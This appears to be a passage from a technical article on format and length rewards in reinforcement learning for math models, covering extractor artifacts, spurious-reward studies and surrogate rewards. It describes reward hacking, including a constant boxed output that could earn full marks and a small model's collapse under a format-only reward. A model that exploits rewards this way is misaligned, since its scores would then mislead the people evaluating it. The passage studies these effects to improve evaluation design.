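As in the cold-start example, a model can score higher just by moving its existing answers to the place the extractor reads.

*Same Answer, New Box* measures this effect on models that other groups had already trained and released. It takes outputs from a model before and after reinforcement learning and reads them twice. One reading uses an extractor copied from public code, and the other uses a fixed extractor that also accepts an answer stated in the text. The format gain is

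gain with the public extractor − gain with the fixed extractor

On 500 multiple-choice science questions, one model gained 30.6 points when the extractor read only boxed answers, but 9.8 points when the fixed extractor was used on the same outputs. Across four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models and three multiple-choice tests outside mathematics, switching to the fixed extractor cut the average gain from 22.5 points to 4.0, so about 82 per cent of the original gain came from format. That share was 77 per cent when language models, rather than the fixed extractor, read the responses.

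These percentages depend heavily on the model and the extractor. For a 32-billion-parameter model trained with a different recipe, only about 2 per cent of the gain came from format. The four smaller pairs all come from one family of releases, and the paper generated its own outputs, so it doesn't show that any published result is wrong by this much. A second extractor can fail too. In a pilot on a Llama model, the fixed extractor showed a 19-point loss because training had moved answers to places it didn't cover. Still, the check is easy to run because it needs only stored outputs and no further training.

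### Large gains from rewards that ignore the answer

A format reward can raise scores for reasons other than layout. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several binary rewards. The model scored 49.4 per cent on MATH-500 before training, and these are its gains after 300 steps.

| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| A right answer | 29.1 |
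| An answer that matched a chosen wrong one | 24.1 |
| Nothing in particular (a random half of outputs) | 21.4 |
| Any box that wasn't empty | 13.8 |

These figures come from the June 2025 version. An earlier summary, which Chandak, Goel and Prabhu quote, gave gains of 16.4 points for format rewards and 28.8 for rewarding right answers. The current abstract, which Shao and colleagues revised in February 2026, keeps the figures for random rewards and right answers but no longer gives one for format. The format result also depends on the checkpoint. At step 150 the same model scored 71.4 per cent, a gain of 22.0 points, so its score either fell later or varied a lot between checkpoints.

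The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models gained from the format reward, but Llama and OLMo models mostly showed little change or got worse. Shao and colleagues trace much of the difference to a behaviour they call code reasoning, in which a model writes Python to work through a problem without running it. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did this in 65 per cent of its answers. Those answers were right 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 28.0 per cent for the rest. Training with spurious rewards raised the share of answers with code reasoning to over 90 per cent.

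Two further experiments suggest that much of the gain from the format reward came from a change in how the model approached the problems, rather than from better placement of its answers. When the researchers rewarded only boxed answers that contained no Python, the gain disappeared. When they made every answer begin with a sentence about using Python, accuracy rose by 15.0 points without any training, slightly more than the final gain from the format reward. OLMo2-7B-SFT reasons badly in code, and a plain format reward made it worse, but one that also excluded Python raised its score by 8.9 points.

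Later papers disagree about why random rewards help. The current version of *Spurious Rewards* points to GRPO's clipping, which can amplify habits the model already has. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes that explanation and finds that stronger models are more likely to gain. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two checkpoints of OLMo-2 on identical outputs with identical random rewards and got different results, so the quality of the outputs can't be the only factor. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that random rewards activate memorised answers.

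Memorisation is a serious concern when testing Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) examined whether Qwen's training data had included the test problems. According to Gupta and Joshi, the model completed 54.6 per cent of the problems when given the first 60 per cent of each, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. On a clean test, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

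Chandak and colleagues compared the starting scores reported in seven papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised scores for the same models. They found that most of the papers reported starting scores that were much too low. Better prompts, sampling settings and answer parsing would have recovered part of the gain without training. The 15-point rise from a single opening sentence fits this criticism well.

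A random reward favours no output on average, so any steady gain from training on it needs another explanation, such as clipping. A format reward can change the model's approach because it consistently favours outputs that end in a boxed answer, and outputs in one style are more likely to do so.

### Training on format and length without the answers

*Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* tests how far a model can get without reference answers. Its format reward is 1 if the output contains a box with valid mathematics in it, which excludes an empty box or "x +* 2". The paper then adds a length reward. For an output that takes up a fraction *x* of the maximum length, with a turning point *p* of one half, the length reward is

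1 − (1 − *x*/*p*)², if *x* is at most *p*

1 − 2 × ((*x* − *p*) / (1 − *p*))², if *x* is greater than *p*

The length reward rises from 0 to 1 at half the maximum length, then falls to −1 at the limit. An output in the wrong format cannot earn a positive total. The scores below are averages over three sets of competition problems.

| Model | Before training | Right answers rewarded | Format only | Format and length |
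|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.6 | 53.0 | 51.6 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 56.2 | 64.5 | 62.6 | 62.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B with extra mathematics training | 18.7 | 38.7 | 30.4 | 35.7 |
| Mathstral-7B | 23.6 | 32.9 | 27.7 | 31.8 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 3.8 points higher when rewarded for format and length than when rewarded for correct answers, but more than half of that lead comes from two extra problems on AIME. Rewarding format alone was much weaker for the Llama and Mistral models. On MATH-500, it raised Mathstral's score by only 0.6 points, against 10.4 for the correctness reward. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's gains don't seem to come entirely from memorised tests. On three test sets that the researchers consider uncontaminated, its score rose from 5.2 to 14.6 per cent with the format reward alone and to 18.8 per cent with length added.

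This reward fails the constant-output test because a fixed text of half the maximum length, with the number 1 in a box, would earn full marks on every problem. The models still improved over about 100 steps, probably because they began with real solutions and rarely or never wrote anything like that text. Failing the test therefore shows that a model could learn to exploit the reward, but not that it will within a given run. A weaker model, or the same models in a longer run, might find the exploit, as the 0.5-billion-parameter model's collapse under a format-only reward suggests.

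The paper also measured repetition by the longest repeated passage in each output. Repetition was high at the start, mainly because the model stacked one answer box after another, but the stacked boxes were gone after 15 steps. The same thing happened in the run that rewarded right answers, so the change can't be attributed to the format reward or the length reward, although the researchers take it as evidence that their reward limits repetition. This result suggests that a designer working with a capable model can wait a few steps before adding a guard against stacked boxes. The length reward led to some repetition later, and the paper includes an output in which the model solves the same equation again and again.

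### Judging a format bonus

Both studies show that a rise in accuracy after adding a format bonus is weak evidence that the model has learned to reason better. One way to separate the effects is to split accuracy into two parts:

accuracy = share of outputs with a readable answer × accuracy among those outputs

The last column is the overall accuracy on MATH-500 divided by the share of answers in the right format, calculated from the figures in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*. This gives the accuracy among well-formatted answers, assuming that only those count as right.

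| Training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Right format | Accuracy | Accuracy among well-formatted outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3% | 61.7% | 70.7% |
| Format reward | 96.3% | 70.1% | 72.8% |
| Correctness reward | 95.0% | 74.0% | 77.9% |

The format reward raised accuracy by 8.4 points. If the newly formatted answers were right as often as the rest, better formatting accounts for about 6.4 of those points. The correctness reward did more to improve the answers themselves. This split is approximate, since a model may break the format mostly on hard problems, but calculating it takes only data that a run should already log.

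The paper also measures the share of problems that at least one of 64 outputs solves. On MATH-500 this share hardly changed. It was 94.0 per cent both before training and after training with the format reward, and 94.4 per cent after training with the correctness reward. The researchers conclude that none of the rewards taught the model new mathematics. Their AIME results support this conclusion less clearly, because the correctness reward raised the share from 63.3 to 73.3 per cent, though the difference is only three problems.

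A control run tests the reward more directly. The lay summary of the ICML 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends spurious-reward baselines and tests on several model families. Gupta and Joshi also recommend random and format rewards as baselines, and test problems newer than the model. For a format bonus, the most useful comparison is between three runs from the same starting model, one rewarded for correctness alone, one for format alone, and one for both. The starting model should also be scored fairly, with a clear prompt and a lenient answer extractor.

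If the bonus only makes answers easier to read, it may still be worth having. These gains tend to come early, as they did in the format-only runs, so a designer can give the bonus only to correct answers once the format term levels off.
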